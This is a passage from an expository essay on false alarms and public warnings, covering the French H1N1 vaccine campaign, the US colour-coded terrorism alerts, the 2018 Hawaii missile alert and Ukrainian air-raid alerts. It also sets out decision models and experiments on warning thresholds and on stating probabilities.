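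Some of the best evidence that the episode damaged trust comes from France. The government ordered 94 million doses, but only about 8% of the population took the vaccine. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues reported in 2013 that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general had risen from 8.5% in 2005 to 38.2% in 2010. That is a far larger change than any in the studies of tornadoes or hurricanes. But the surveys were five years apart, and in that time the French had argued about the vaccine's safety, its cost, the government's dealings with manufacturers and whether the danger was real. Most people had refused the vaccine before anyone could know how mild the pandemic would be, so disappointment over a false alarm can't explain their refusal.

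Warnings about bird flu have gone on for longer without a clear outcome. In 2005 David Nabarro, who led the United Nations' response to the disease, said a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The H5N1 virus has since killed hundreds of people and vast numbers of birds, and in 2024 it began spreading among American dairy cattle. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ended its emergency response in July 2025, it had recorded 70 human cases and one death in the country, with no known spread between people.

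The bird flu warnings are unresolved, since the virus could still adapt to people, but someone who has heard them for twenty years may treat them as false alarms. Evidence that people do so is mostly anecdotal, like Mackie's account of the New Zealanders whose friends laughed at them for preparing. Researchers would also struggle to isolate the effect now, because anyone they asked would have lived through COVID-19, which gave people a reason to take pandemic warnings seriously but also left many tired of hearing about pandemics.

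## Security threat levels, missile alerts and air-raid sirens

Terrorism alerts, like the warnings about bird flu, seldom have a clear outcome. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which rated the danger of terrorism by one of five colours: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The government never used green or blue. The level started at yellow and went up eight times.

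| Raised | Lowered | Who was on alert | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | Whole country | Anniversary of the 2001 attacks |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | Whole country | Reports of plans to attack hotels and apartment buildings |
| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | Whole country | War with Iraq |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
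| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | Whole country | More intelligence reports before the holidays |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | Financial firms in and around New York and Washington | Intelligence about specific targets |
| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | Public transport | Bombings in London |
| 10 August 2006 | Still orange in September 2009 | Aviation (red for three days for flights from Britain) | Plot to bomb flights from Britain |

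The Secretary of Homeland Security set the colour-coded threat level after consulting other senior officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008). They considered how credible, well corroborated, specific and imminent the threat was, and how much harm it could do. But the government never said what evidence each colour required, and it usually gave no place or date for the threat, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the level had been right.

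It was also unclear what anyone should do. Federal agencies had a list of measures for each colour. At orange, for instance, they restricted access to their buildings and took extra precautions at public events. State and local governments, companies and the public got the same list as a recommendation, without any changes to suit them. Some cities cancelled police leave and switched on surveillance cameras. The police chief of Portland, Maine, told the Senate that he learned of changes in the level from CNN and heard from the authorities eight hours later.

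According to *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), the advisory issued with the May 2003 alert named dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels and banks among the possible targets and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. At Christmas that year, officials raised the level to orange and told people to travel as planned. Kenneth Allen, who ran a group campaigning for better public warnings, asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was serious.

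### Alerts that depend on trust

The federal government can't order cities, states or companies to protect themselves against terrorists, so it has to persuade them that protection is worth the cost. Shapiro and Cohen argue that it can do this either by sharing what it knows or by being so trusted that its word is enough. The colour-coded system gave people very little information, so it depended on trust and had no way to replace that trust once people lost it.

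Their reasoning uses the same arithmetic as the false alarm ratio, except that the quantities are now beliefs. Suppose a city official thinks there is a chance *p* of an attack this month, a chance *d* that the government would issue an alert before an attack, and a chance *f* that it would issue one when no attack was coming. After an alert, the official should believe that

chance of an attack = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

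With *N* equally likely targets, each one's chance of being hit is this figure divided by *N*. Each time an alert passes without an attack or an arrest, the official's estimate of *f* rises, and the next alert is less convincing.

With *p* at 5%, *d* at 80% and *f* at 10%, an alert raises the chance of an attack to about 30%. If uneventful alerts push *f* up to 30%, the next alert raises the chance to only 12%. The number of targets an alert covers matters more in this example. If a trusted alert covers 1,000 targets, each has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of being hit, while if a distrusted alert covers 20, each has about a 1 in 160 chance. The distrusted alert therefore gives each target about 20 times as much reason to hire guards, because it is more specific.

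Shapiro and Cohen nevertheless prefer that the government build trust rather than release specific information. Publishing details can expose an informant, and companies not listed as targets may relax, so terrorists could attack them instead. They propose that the government agree in advance with cities and industries on a set of measures and on the quality of intelligence that would justify each. If the government then asked a company to double its guards, the company could infer that the evidence was strong without seeing it.

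Some evidence suggests that local agencies responded less over time. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time but then left it at yellow because the federal warnings contained so little specific information. These are only two cases, and they don't show that officials had stopped believing the alerts. A police chief could believe an alert and still cut back, because overtime is expensive and an attack that is quite likely somewhere in the United States may be very unlikely in Phoenix.

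Surveys from 2003, soon after the system began, found that 73% of Americans could name the colour of the current threat level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert. The low figure isn't evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because the government had told people to carry on as normal.

### Suspicion that the alerts were political

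In August 2004, President George W. Bush was running for re-election and the alert for financial firms had just begun. In one poll that month, 38% of likely voters believed the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. In another, 40% of the public thought politics was at least part of the reason for raising the threat level. Howard Dean, who had sought the Democratic nomination to run against Bush, said on CNN that it was impossible to know how much of the alert was real and how much was politics.

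People had some grounds for suspicion. In February 2003 an anonymous official told reporters that the government was lowering the level so that it could raise it again when the war with Iraq began, without having to go to red. The level went back up 18 days later. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, said in 2005 that other officials had sometimes pressed to raise the level on evidence he thought too weak. Research that Shapiro and Cohen cite found that Bush's approval rating rose by almost three percentage points after major terrorism warnings. This shows that alerts were politically useful, but not that anyone issued them for that reason.

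Someone who thinks an alert is an election tactic can ignore it without waiting to see whether it was false. These polls therefore fit the idea that people doubt the warner's honesty better than the idea that they learn from false alarms. We can't tell from either poll whether suspicion had grown with each uneventful alert. Many of those who suspected a political motive in 2004 may have done so only because they disliked the president.

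### Attacks that never came

A terrorism alert, unlike a hurricane warning, can prevent the event it warns of, because terrorists may call off an attack when they see extra guards. Shapiro and Cohen describe this as a paradox, because an alert that prevents an attack looks just like a false alarm and so makes people trust the next one less. The public would have seen the same uneventful weeks whether every orange alert had scared off a real plot or every plot had been imaginary.

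Security measures do sometimes deter attackers. The group that killed over 200 people in Bali, Indonesia, in October 2002 had first considered attacking the US embassy in Jakarta, but its members watched the building, found it well protected and chose easier targets. Even a real deterrent effect may therefore only move an attack elsewhere.

There is no public evidence either way for the American alerts. None of them ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Arrests in London followed the August 2004 alert, but nothing suggests that the alert led to them. Governments could publicise the attacks they prevent, but politicians have an incentive to claim such successes whether or not they are real, so the public has reason to discount the claims.

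### From too many alerts to too few

In 2009 the new Secretary of Homeland Security, Janet Napolitano, asked a task force to review the system. The task force found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

The task force also thought that the alerts had worked reasonably well for police forces, local governments and companies, particularly once they covered single regions or industries. But Shapiro and Cohen had written two years earlier that law enforcement all but ignored the alerts. The task force included mayors, governors and police chiefs, who knew how their own agencies used the alerts but may have been reluctant to say they had ignored them.

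One of the task force's main complaints was that the level went up more easily than it came down. In its summary, which Security Debrief reposted, the task force wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways". It recommended that an alert lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified extending it, and that officials explain afterwards what had happened to the threat. Even a member of the Homeland Security Advisory Council had lost track of the colours. In the council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), he says he had assumed that New York, Washington and most other big cities had been at orange since 2001. The chairman replied that most of the country was at yellow.

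Napolitano replaced the colours in 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System, whose alerts were for credible and specific threats. The new threshold was so high that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had never issued an alert when Jeh Johnson, a later secretary, reviewed the system, according to a DHS fact sheet. Johnson therefore added "bulletins" for more general dangers, each with an end date. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued in June about possible violence connected with the conflict with Iran, expired in September as specified.

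By 2026 the complaint had reversed, and the Department of Homeland Security was being criticized for staying silent. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and over the next few weeks an attacker struck a synagogue in Michigan and there were shootings in Virginia and Texas. By mid-March the department had still not issued a new bulletin, and a former official called the silence "baffling", according to The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026). The alert system's website said it was not being updated because of a lapse in government funding, an excuse that the security consultant Charles Sowell found inadequate in his opinion piece for HSToday, *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026). In one poll, 77% of voters already expected a terrorist attack in response to the war, so a bulletin might have added little unless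 it told them what to do.

### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message read, "Seek immediate shelter. This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it by mistake during an exercise. The correction took 38 minutes (Warren, 2019, *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*).

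Unlike a terrorism alert, the 2018 Hawaii missile alert named a danger, a place and an action, and it was later confirmed to be false. In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) asked residents what they had done and whether they would trust future warnings. Most had not taken shelter straight away. They checked the news and social media, watched what their neighbours were doing and called other people, behaviour that disaster researchers call "milling". Some believed they were about to die and that nothing they did would help.

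Some of them said afterwards that they no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency. But people also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, so they did not distrust all official warnings equally. DeYoung added that false alarms generally don't make people disregard later alarms, though this was her reading of other disaster research, not a finding from Hawaii.

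Hawaiians might have trusted tsunami warnings more than missile alerts even before the false alarm. Tsunamis have killed people there within living memory, while no missile from another country has ever reached the islands. DeYoung and colleagues surveyed people only after the event, so they couldn't compare trust before and after it. They also recruited volunteers through social media and email, which probably produced a sample of people who were unusually upset, interested or likely to look for news online. The survey doesn't show what people would do if they received another missile alert.

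A false alarm can do harm even if people still trust the source. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, studied Twitter posts and found that many people stayed afraid for days after the correction (UC Irvine, 2019). Someone who remembers that fear may take the next warning more seriously, or may look for any reason not to believe it.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Wartime alerts let researchers record how the same people respond to repeated warnings, which the Hawaii study could not do. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examines 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People received the alerts through a phone app, the messaging service Telegram and ordinary sirens. Each alert covered a city, a district or a whole province and announced only the start and end of the danger.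 The median alert lasted an hour, and the longest, in Luhansk in the east, lasted 183 days.

The researchers bought anonymous location records for about 17 million mobile devices, roughly 60% of those in Ukraine. For every alert, they measured how far the devices in the area moved each minute, from ten minutes before it began to thirty minutes after. Movement was steady beforehand and rose sharply once the alert sounded. Since people could not have known the exact minute in advance, the alert almost certainly caused the increase.

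Van Dijcke and colleagues inferred that these people were heading for a shelter, but nobody observed whether they reached one. The evidence was that they moved suddenly and that, in the first months, many devices also dropped in altitude, as they would if their owners were going down to a basement.

The response was strong in March and April and still fairly strong in May and June, but much weaker from July to September. It fell in both cities and the countryside, but more in cities. The researchers considered four explanations.

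| Possible reason for the decline | What the researchers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| People were using underground shelters close by | Changes in the altitude of devices | Devices moved downwards after early alerts, but hardly at all by late summer |
| People were staying indoors with two walls between them and the street | Devices away from home, or on the move | Almost the same decline |
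| People had learned that alerts were often false | Areas with more and fewer recent false alarms | A similar decline in both |
| People were worn out by alerts | Areas with more and less time under alert in the previous 21 days | No difference at first, then a steeper decline in areas with more time under alert |

They concluded that the main cause was alert fatigue. The check on indoor sheltering is the least convincing of the four. People at work are away from home but can still shelter in an inner corridor, and a sample of devices that kept moving throughout the alert excludes anyone who stopped to take cover.

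### Was it fatigue or false alarms?

Only the third check bears on the cry-wolf effect. For each alert, Van Dijcke and colleagues counted the alerts in the same area that had passed without an attack in the previous 3, 7 and 14 days. They then split the alerts at the median of this count. If people were adjusting to the accuracy of the alerts, those who had heard fewer false alarms should have kept responding for longer, but they didn't.

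This is better evidence than most of the tornado studies, because it covers real behaviour by millions of people during repeated warnings. It counts against a large cry-wolf effect but doesn't rule one out, because the two halves may not have differed much from a resident's point of view. When an alert covers a province and a missile hits one town, the researchers record an accurate alert, but most people in the province have spent another hour in a basement for nothing. Wherever they live, people who have been through a hundred alerts without hearing an explosion may conclude that the next one isn't meant for them.

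The evidence for fatigue has a similar weakness. People who had spent more time under alert had also spent more time waiting for attacks that didn't reach them, so the fourth check can't fully separate tiredness from learning. The researchers also describe the decline as only "marginally greater" among people exposed to longer alerts.

On days when the government also issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, such as around Independence Day in August, the response to local alerts was about 50% larger than usual for that stage of the war. People who had stopped trusting the government's warnings would have had little reason to respond to another. Public holidays might have changed how people moved, and they gave people a reason to expect an attack even without a warning, but the result suggests that much of the lost response could be recovered.

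Within the same alert area, people whose devices were 275 km farther from the front line responded about half as strongly. Both groups had the same siren and the same number of alerts, so the gap probably reflects how much danger people thought they were in. A weaker sense of danger could also explain some of the decline over the summer, since many Ukrainians had by then survived months of war and may have felt safer than they were.

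It also makes sense that the accuracy of individual alerts mattered little in Ukraine. Missiles kept landing there, so Ukrainians, like Israelis under missile fire, had plenty of recent proof that the danger was real. Americans had little recent proof of terrorism at home, which would help explain why the colour-coded warnings became less effective after so few alerts.

### Lives saved and lost

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that moving in response to the alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties, or 1,269 if some people would have taken shelter anyway. They report these as 45% and 35% of the roughly 3,600 recorded casualties. By these estimates, there would have been about 4,900 to 5,200 casualties without the alerts, so the response prevented 26% to 31% of potential casualties.

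The researchers estimate that another 8% to 15% of casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start. All these figures depend on a link between movement and casualties that the researchers measured in the first months of the war and applied to the rest, adjusting for how intense and deadly the attacks were. Places where people moved quickly may have been safer for other reasons, such as having more shelters. The estimates are therefore rough, but if they are approximately right, Ukrainians gained far more by responding to alerts than they lost by responding less as they grew tired of them.

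## How readily to warn, and in what words

Other warners can't assume their alerts will do as much good as Ukraine's. How much good an alert does depends partly on how likely a danger must be before they warn of it, and on how they word the warning.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose that responding to a warning costs *C* and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of *L*. When the chance of danger is *p*, a response saves *pL* on average and costs *C* for certain. It is therefore worth warning people when

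*p* > *C* / *L*

If the loss is a hundred times the cost of responding, the warning threshold is 1%. A hundred responses then cost as much as one loss, so people break even with 99 false alarms for every true one. The rule assumes responding prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 2%.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's village. They price an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three sheep at $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. The villagers ignored a true alarm after two false ones, so they wouldn't tolerate a false alarm ratio of 67%.

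With a 10% threshold, up to 90% of the boy's warnings could be false. The actual share would be lower, because he would also shout when a wolf was much more likely than that. If his estimates were accurate and spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 45% of his warnings would be false. But most estimates of a rare danger are low, which would bring the share closer to 90%.

Some people who defend early warnings about AI use the same arithmetic. They point out that someone who warns of a small chance of disaster hasn't been proved wrong when nothing happens, and they want listeners to judge a warner's whole record instead of mocking each false alarm. They treat impatience as a mistake for listeners to correct. It may well be one, but the arithmetic leaves out the harm of losing those listeners in the meantime.

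Some listeners also have good reason to stop responding to warnings. Losing sheep to a wolf may be a hundred times as bad as making a search for a shepherd who owns most of the flock, but only ten times as bad as a trip up the hill for a neighbour who owns two or three. If fewer than one in ten of the shepherd's warnings are true, the neighbour is right to stay at home, even though the shepherd is right to keep shouting.

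### When false alarms drive people away

If only 60% of people respond to warnings, and always the same 60%, the best threshold for issuing one is the same as if everyone responded. Each warning causes 40% less disruption and expense and prevents 40% less damage, so the balance between them doesn't change. The threshold should rise only if extra false alarms reduce the share who respond.

Suppose that over some years a town's forecasters see 60 occasions with a 5% chance of a flood, 20 with a 20% chance and 10 with a 60% chance. On average, these will bring 3, 4 and 6 floods respectively. Responding costs the town 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50, so the threshold under the simple rule is 2% and the forecasters should warn all 90 times. The last three columns of the table show the net benefit under different assumptions about who responds.

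| Forecasters warn when the chance is | Warnings (true) | False alarm ratio | Everyone responds | Response falls slightly | Response falls steeply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 90 (13) | 86% | 560 | 464 | 81 |
| 20% or more | 30 (10) | 67% | 470 | 407 | 157 |
| 60% | 10 (6) | 40% | 290 | 267 | 174 |

In the "slightly" column, the share of people who respond falls by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio, and it is still best to warn every time. In the "steeply" column, the share of warnings people respond to matches the share that turn out true, as it did for most of the students in Bliss's alarm experiment. The forecasters should then warn only when the chance of a flood is at least 60%, even though they will fail to warn of 7 of the 13 floods.

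The 5% warnings are worth giving unless they drive away more than 16% of the people who would otherwise respond. They raise the false alarm ratio by 19 points, and the tornado studies disagree about how much harm that would do. Trainor and colleagues' estimates imply that about 16% fewer people shelter for every ten-point rise, so a 19-point rise would be more than enough to justify a higher threshold for warning. Lim and colleagues' results are consistent with a fall of at most about 11% over the whole 19 points, in which case the 5% warnings would still be worth giving.

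Roulston and Smith worked out a more general version. In their simplest case, forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, responding costs almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold. If forecasters warn at 10%, one person in ten responds, and if they warn only when they are certain, everybody does. With a threshold of *t*, the warnings cover a share 1 − *t*² of all events, so the share of losses they prevent is

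*t*(1 − *t*²)

The warnings prevent the largest share of losses when the threshold *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the simple rule would put it near zero. At 58% they prevent 38% of losses, compared with 10% at a threshold of 10%. The UK Met Office was then using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith observe that this looks too high if only costs and losses matter, but that imperfect compliance might justify it.

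They then varied how sharply people react to false alarms. Adjusting the threshold helped most when people were only moderately intolerant. In one such case, where responding cost 1% of the loss, raising the threshold for warning from a 1% probability to 30% increased the share of people who responded from about 40% to 79% and halved the combined cost of damage and precautions. The adjustment saved less than 5% when people were very intolerant and confident forecasts were rare, because those people waited for a near-certain forecast. It also saved little when responding cost half as much as the loss.

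The savings are large only when the event is common. In the case where costs halved, the event happened on nearly half of all occasions. If it happens on one occasion in ten and nothing else changes, the same formula gives a best threshold of about 6% and a saving of about 17%. If it happens on one occasion in a hundred, the best threshold is about 1.2% and the saving is under 1%. In this model, someone who warns of rare disasters gains little by waiting to be surer.

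The results differ for floods. *Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) simulates a thousand years of floods in a community whose preparedness depends equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in warnings. Memory fades a little each year without flood damage. Trust rises by 0.1 after a true warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. In one run, several false alarms in a row around year 435 reduced trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but it did more damage than in a version of the model without trust.

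When Sawada and colleagues left trust out of their model and made precautions free, the best policy was to warn at the slightest chance of a flood. With trust included, forecasters did better with a higher threshold for warning, even though precautions were still free, because each false alarm made later floods more damaging by reducing trust. The threshold had to be especially high if a false alarm reduced trust more than a missed flood did.

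Sawada and colleagues found that trust mattered more where high levees made floods rare. The apparent conflict with Roulston and Smith's model arises because rarity has different effects in the two models. In Roulston and Smith's, confident forecasts of rare events are also rare. In the flood model, forecasters predict the river equally well however high the levees are, and rarity matters because people forget past floods, so only trust in warnings keeps them prepared. Sawada and colleagues also found that adjusting the warning threshold to account for trust matters more as forecasts improve. Both models therefore suggest that a warner should raise the threshold to protect trust only if a more certain warning is likely to come in time.

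The weakest part of the flood model is its rule for trust, which Sawada and colleagues acknowledge the data don't fully support. They based it partly on Simmons and Sutter's casualty estimates, which contain no measure of trust. Under the rule, trust keeps falling whenever mistakes outnumber true warnings. But people often tolerate a much higher proportion of mistakes than that, as most American women do with mammograms.

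### What silence costs

A higher threshold also means more missed events. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, ran a machine-learning forecast on past seismic records from five volcanoes and calculated what would have happened if authorities had acted on it. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecast would have given 40 false alarms but cut losses by about 90%. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, it would have cut losses over about a decade by 36%.

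There was only one eruption at Ontake to test the forecast on, and the analysis assumed that people would obey every alert. That assumption is more reasonable for a volcano's hiking trails than for a town, because officials can close a trail without persuading anyone that the danger is real. Where officials do need to persuade people, Ardid and colleagues suggest issuing fewer separate alerts instead of raising the threshold. An alert could stay in force until the risk has been low for several days, so that it doesn't switch on and off with every tremor. With a five-day rule, Whakaari would have been under alert on 118 of 1,645 days, including the days before the fatal eruption.

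Missed events affect later behaviour too. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) compared their effects with those of false alarms in an online experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. Participants started each of ten imaginary seasons with 500 points, worth £5, and lost them all if extreme weather struck when they had no protection. Before each season, they saw a forecast and said how much they would pay for protection. The forecast came with a warning if the stated chance of extreme weather was 60% or more.

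In the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts; 13% of its seasons were false alarms and another 13% were missed events. A second group got forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and 48% of its seasons were false alarms. A third got forecasts that often understated the danger, and 47% of its seasons were missed events. In the tenth season all three groups got accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared how much each group offered to pay.

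| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed events | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced spending on protection after a warning by about 8%, a weak cry-wolf effect. In the group given false alarms, only about 42% of warnings had come true, so someone relying only on experience would have offered around 210 points for protection. The average offer was 305, much closer to what the group given accurate warnings offered.

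Missed events raised spending by 19% when there was no warning, presumably because people had stopped believing the all-clear. The researchers had expected missed events to reduce trust in warnings too, but this group also spent slightly more after a warning, perhaps because they had concluded that the forecasts understated every danger. Such people will be well protected in the next disaster, but they will waste money in safe years, and in real life they might not survive the event that nobody warned them about. Ripberger and colleagues' tornado survey is less encouraging, since missed tornadoes were associated with lower trust in forecasters.

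The harm from false alarms also lasted longer than the harm from missed events. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced spending in the tenth about as much as those in the last three did, while early missed events had less effect than recent ones.

But people may be willing to pay for alarms that are often false. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee found that when the harmful event was unlikely, the price people would pay for a warning signal didn't fall as much as it should have when false alarms became more costly.

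### Stating the chance

Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to state a probability, such as a 30% chance of a flood, instead of choosing a threshold for issuing a flat warning. Forecasters then don't have to guess what responding will cost people or how many false alarms they will tolerate, because the people who bear the costs can make those judgments themselves.

LeClerc and Joslyn compared the two approaches in an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) and, in more detail, in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Psychology students at the University of Washington played managers who decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of imaginary money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least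 20%. The researchers analysed the decisions of 354 students.

Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Most also got advice from a computer, which recommended salting the roads when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the groups with advice also saw the chance of freezing. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. In the table, the cost of each student's decisions is based on each night's chance of freezing, not on whether the roads froze.

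| Computer advises salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the false alarm ratio by four points but made no significant difference to students' trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved them $59 a night. That closed nearly half the gap between what they spent and the best they could have done, which was the $920 a night they would have spent by always following the 20% advice. Adding the probability also made them follow the advice more often. Their trust rose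 from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The experiment did find a cry-wolf effect at the highest false alarm ratio. Students who always followed the 10% advice would have lost exactly as much as those who always followed the 30% advice, but students followed the 30% advice more closely. It gave 18 false alarms, compared with 38 for the 10% advice. Distrust may not explain the whole difference, though, because the 10% advice was to salt on 56 nights out of 60, so students could learn very little from it about which nights were dangerous. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate and called false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed weather warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

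Students rated the 40% advice the most trustworthy on average, but they followed it less than the 20% or 30% advice. LeClerc suspects the 11 freezing nights it missed made them less willing to follow it. A warning agency that used opinion polls to choose its threshold might therefore set it too high.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, also found that people respond better to a probability than to a recommendation. Their students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. In the version most like a disaster warning, paying cost 75 tokens and the loss was 100, so it was best to pay only when the loss was at least 75% likely, which it usually wasn't. When it was, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, those who saw only a recommendation paid 62% of the time, and those who saw both paid 82% of the time.

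In Bolton and Katok's study, wrong forecasts made students less willing to depart from their usual choice, especially if they saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok think a flat recommendation sounds more certain than it is, so people judge it more harshly when it turns out wrong. But they counted both false alarms and unexpected losses as wrong forecasts, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms.

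Percentages can help people decide what to do even when warnings change from minute to minute, as they do for tornadoes. In Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues' *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, 489 students tracked 40 imaginary storms, with seven forecasts for each, and chose whether and when to shelter. Those who saw a percentage understood the danger best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. Colours led students to overestimate the chance of a tornado and to confuse it with the tornado's strength.

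The participants in these experiments had little to lose. LeClerc's students could win a few dollars, Bolton and Katok's earned $17 on average, and Gulacsik's played for points. Nobody had to spend a night in a school gymnasium or face laughing neighbours because of a false alarm, so the experiments could easily underestimate how much false alarms discourage people. They could also overestimate it, because the students found out immediately whether each warning was true and had dozens of chances to learn from their mistakes, while a town may hear its siren once a year. The comparison between wordings is more reliable, because participants were assigned to them at random. But in all three experiments, responding cost at least a fifth as much as the loss, so we can learn little from them about dangers for which a 1% chance is enough reason to act.

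### When the chance is small

When a danger is unlikely but still worth guarding against, stating its probability can lead people to do nothing. In LeClerc's road-salting experiments, when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice.

Qin, Joslyn and colleagues found the same problem with tornadoes in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (2024). Their two experiments compared the usual outline of a warned area with versions that also gave the chance of a tornado. The probabilities improved understanding and trust. But when the outline included places with only a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions to shelter where the chance was low and more where it was high. When the outline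 was drawn at about 30%, people who saw probabilities did better overall. The effect of stating a probability therefore depends on the threshold for warning, and a warner who wants people to act on a 10% chance may get less action by stating it.

Qin and colleagues also interviewed people who had experienced tornadoes, who said they wouldn't shelter at a 10% chance of one but would look for more information and pass it on. That may be enough when a second, surer warning is likely to follow, but it would be of little use to people below a failing dam.

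One alternative is to compare the danger with its usual level. In a later experiment, LeClerc told some students that the odds of extreme cold were, for instance, six times greater than on a typical winter night. This might make a 17% chance sound more urgent, but on the other nights, when extreme cold was unlikely, students who saw such comparisons made worse decisions and trusted the forecasts less than those who saw percentages.

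Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and hear a small chance as a firm prediction. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, no wolf comes on the first day, and the villagers call the boy an alarmist, as if he had said there definitely was one. Ardid and colleagues suggest describing alerts as periods of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. Few people call a day of extreme fire danger a false alarm just because nothing burned. People could still take a rating less seriously if it stayed high for months, as happened with the American colour-coded terrorism alerts.

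A warner could also explain why a small chance justifies action. Bolton and Katok tried something close to this in a second study by telling some students that the advice came from comparing the cost of paying with the average loss from taking the risk. The explanation did not significantly change how often students paid when they should have, whether or not they also saw the probability.

### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

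Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises agencies to explain false alarms after they happen. She says that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, and that explanations can make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms.

Few studies have directly tested whether explaining a false alarm changes how people respond to the next warning. Explanations didn't help in Breznitz's shock experiments, but he measured fear rather than what people did. Bolton and Katok gave their explanation before any forecast had failed, so their study doesn't settle the question either. A better test would give two groups the same false alarm, explain it to only one of them, and record what both do at the next warning.

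## Warnings of events that are distant, prevented or never observed

An agency can explain a false alarm only if it knows the warning was false. People who hear a tornado siren usually learn within the hour whether it was a false alarm. Other warnings stay unresolved for decades, or permanently, for three common reasons.

Some warnings have no date. A seismologist who says that a fault will one day produce a great earthquake isn't wrong if fifty years pass without one. Others are conditional. An engineer may warn that a dam would fail in a flood of a certain size, and no flood that big may ever come. Sometimes people act on a warning and remove the danger, as they may have done after some of the American terrorism alerts. Many warnings about AI have all three features. The forecasters' two-by-two table has no box for any of these cases, but people who see nothing happen are likely to call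 the warning a false alarm anyway.

### Prevented or imaginary

In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000. To save memory, older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and get ages, interest payments and expiry dates wrong. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. There were only scattered failures, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none would have happened without them.

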